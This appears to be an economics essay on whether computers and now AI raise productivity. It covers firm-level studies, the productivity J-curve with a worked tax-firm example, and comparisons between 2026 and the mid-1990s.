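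The two results are consistent. Oliner and Sichel used the 81% return in their own formula and got a contribution of only 0.35 percentage points a year, because a high return on a small stock of computers yields little income. The 81% estimate was also uncertain, with a range of about 40% to 120%, so ordinary returns were only just outside it. Comparing firms also can't rule out that some of the gain was business taken from competitors.

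*Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, a larger study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, compared changes at about 600 firms over different lengths of time between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much as the computers cost. In the version published in 2003, the gain over five to seven years was up to five times as large.

They concluded that computers paid off fully only after firms had reorganised, which takes time. Stock prices seemed to support this. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each $1 of computers a company owned was associated with about $12 of its market value, give or take $4. Rivals could buy the same computers at the same price, so they reasoned that investors must have been paying for things rivals could not buy, such as trained staff and new ways of working.

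Well-run companies may buy more computers and be valued more highly by investors. Wage comparisons have the same problem. Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned 10% to 15% more in the late 1980s, but their training, or the kind of people who got such jobs, could explain part of that. Errors in companies' records of their computers could also explain why measured gains are larger over longer periods, because the errors hide more of the true relationship in one-year changes than in seven-year ones.

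A later study of manufacturing by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) found little sign that industries that used computers heavily had faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did grow faster, employment was falling even faster than output.

### The productivity J-curve

If computers pay off only when firms reorganise, firms must also invest in training staff and redesigning work. This creates valuable assets, but the accounts record only the cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are building these assets and too high later, when the assets produce output. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

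Suppose the tax firm takes five of its 100 staff off client work for a year to redesign how it uses AI. It prepares 47,500 returns that year instead of 50,000, and its recorded productivity falls by 5%. The next year the five return to client work and the firm prepares 53,000 returns, so recorded productivity rises by 11.6%.

If statisticians counted the redesign as output, worth the 2,500 returns the five people would have prepared, productivity would not have fallen in the first year. They would then also have to count the redesign as capital in later years. If it had to earn 30% a year to cover its cost and wear, it would account for 750 returns a year, and total factor productivity would have risen by about 4.5% since the start instead of the recorded 6%.

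In a 2022 talk on the same work, Syverson gave a simplified correction for the whole economy:

true growth ≈ (1 − η) × recorded growth + η × (growth in unmeasured investment − growth in the capital stock)

Both growth rates are for total factor productivity, and η is unmeasured investment as a share of all output, including the unmeasured part. In the example below, true growth is about 1% a year throughout.

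| Stage | η | Growth in unmeasured investment | Growth in the capital stock | Recorded productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms start to reorganise | 2% | 30% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Investment grows in line with capital | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Investment stops growing | 4% | 0% | 5% | 1.25% | 1.0% |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after correcting for the assets that went with computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, or about 0.3 points a year over nearly 50 years. By 2016 the correction was 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware, which had already reached the rising part of the J-curve. The correction for research was small because research spending had grown steadily, so the missing output and the missing capital roughly cancelled out.

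The size of the correction to productivity depends on the stock-market evidence. "The Productivity J-Curve" assumes about $10 of market value for every $1 invested in computers and software, and also tries $5, $3 and $2. At $2, the correction would be a small fraction of its published size. The J-curve also does not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004, which looks larger after the correction.

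### A dip doesn't prove a J-curve

For AI, the J-curve can explain weak productivity figures now and predict strong ones later. In early 2026 economists disagreed about where on the curve the United States was. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thought it might be on the way down, while Ma reported that Brynjolfsson saw a "harvest phase" beginning. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said there might be a J-curve for AI but added "Maybe not".

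The size of the unmeasured investment is even less certain. Syverson's talk gave the example of Australia, which spent an estimated $1.9 billion on AI in 2022. If each dollar came with $5 of unmeasured investment, GDP was about 0.4% higher than recorded. US firms expected to spend about $300 billion on AI in 2026. At the same ratio, their unmeasured investment would be $1.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of what US employers pay their staff. That is hard to believe when AI is involved in only about 1.4% of the country's work. Either the ratio is much lower for AI, or the $300 billion already includes much of the cost of reorganising.

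If firms make just $1 of unmeasured investment for each dollar they spend on AI, and each amount doubled in a year to $300 billion, the unrecorded output grew by about 0.5% of GDP. Counting that growth would turn the 0.42% fall in adjusted total factor productivity in the year to mid-2026 into a slight rise. But a researcher could explain away almost any disappointing figure by assuming a higher ratio of unmeasured investment to AI spending.

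A technology that never pays also begins with a dip, and it can even produce a rise. If the tax firm's redesign turns out to be useless, the firm goes back to preparing 50,000 returns once its staff return to client work:

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns if the redesign works | 50,000 | 47,500 | 53,000 |
| Returns if it is useless | 50,000 | 47,500 | 50,000 |
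| Recorded growth if it works | – | −5.0% | +11.6% |
| Recorded growth if it is useless | – | −5.0% | +5.3% |

Fast growth after a dip is therefore weak evidence of a J-curve. The better test is whether productivity ends up above where it would have been without the technology, and by enough to pay for the redesign. To pass, the tax firm would need to prepare at least 50,750 returns a year.

If spending on training and redesign builds real assets, the firms that reorganised around AI earliest should still lead similar firms after they cut back on that spending. If AI is a poor investment, they will only return to the level of the others, and many will drop the tool. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's comparison of one-year and seven-year gains was an early version of this test. National figures can't separate the two cases until much later, because both look the same during the initial dip in productivity.

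### 2026 and the mid-1990s

Researchers at the San Francisco Fed have compared 2026 with the years just before the computer boom became visible. According to Bove (2026), *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, they observed that labour productivity began to pull ahead of total factor productivity around mid-1996 and has done so again recently. The full benefits of computers appeared in the data several years after 1996.

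Daly recalled that data arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no pick-up in productivity growth, although later revisions showed that the pick-up had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official figures because they didn't fit the surge in technology investment. He looked at data on individual industries and listened to executives, who described trucking companies using satellite navigation to avoid empty trips and retailers using software to keep less stock. He argued that productivity could grow faster without raising inflation, and the Fed was patient about raising interest rates.

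People remember the episode partly because Greenspan turned out to be right. Daly also notes that deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices helped the economy in the 1990s, so computers were only part of the reason it did well.

#### Renting instead of buying

The comparison with the 1990s is weaker because most firms now rent AI instead of buying equipment. In 1996, labour productivity could grow faster than total factor productivity because firms across the economy were buying computers. Now the same gap may mostly reflect new data centres.

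When users rent AI, their gains would appear mainly in total factor productivity. The closest counterpart in Oliner and Sichel's figures is total factor productivity growth outside the computer and chip industries, which doubled from about 0.3% a year in 1991–95 to 0.6% in 1996–99. A similar rise in industries that use AI but don't sell it would be much better evidence that AI makes its users more productive than fast growth in the information sector would be.

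AI is about as large a part of the economy as computers were when Solow made his remark. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" was about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025, and computers earned about 0.9% of business income between 1980 and 1992. The measures differ because "AI GDP" includes the building of new models, but both shares are small enough that a small effect on growth would be unsurprising. AI spending is growing much faster than computer spending did, so AI's size could stop explaining a small effect sooner.

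Renting could also make the dip deeper in firms' accounts. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys found high returns on software, research, design, training and organisation in *Unveiling the J-curve*, a study of Belgian companies. Firms often record this spending as intermediate inputs, so their accounts overstate the inputs they use up and understate their investment. A firm that buys a server spreads the cost over several years, but a firm that pays for a subscription subtracts the full cost from value added immediately, while its staff are still learning to use it.

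A firm that owned a disappointing computer in 1990 might as well have kept using it. An AI subscription is easy to cancel, so a firm that renews one after three years must still expect it to be worth the price. Renewals are therefore better evidence than first purchases, though they don't show how much a firm gains beyond what it pays. To measure that gain as Brynjolfsson and Hitt did, researchers would need to know what each firm spends on AI, training and redesign, and company accounts rarely list any of these separately.
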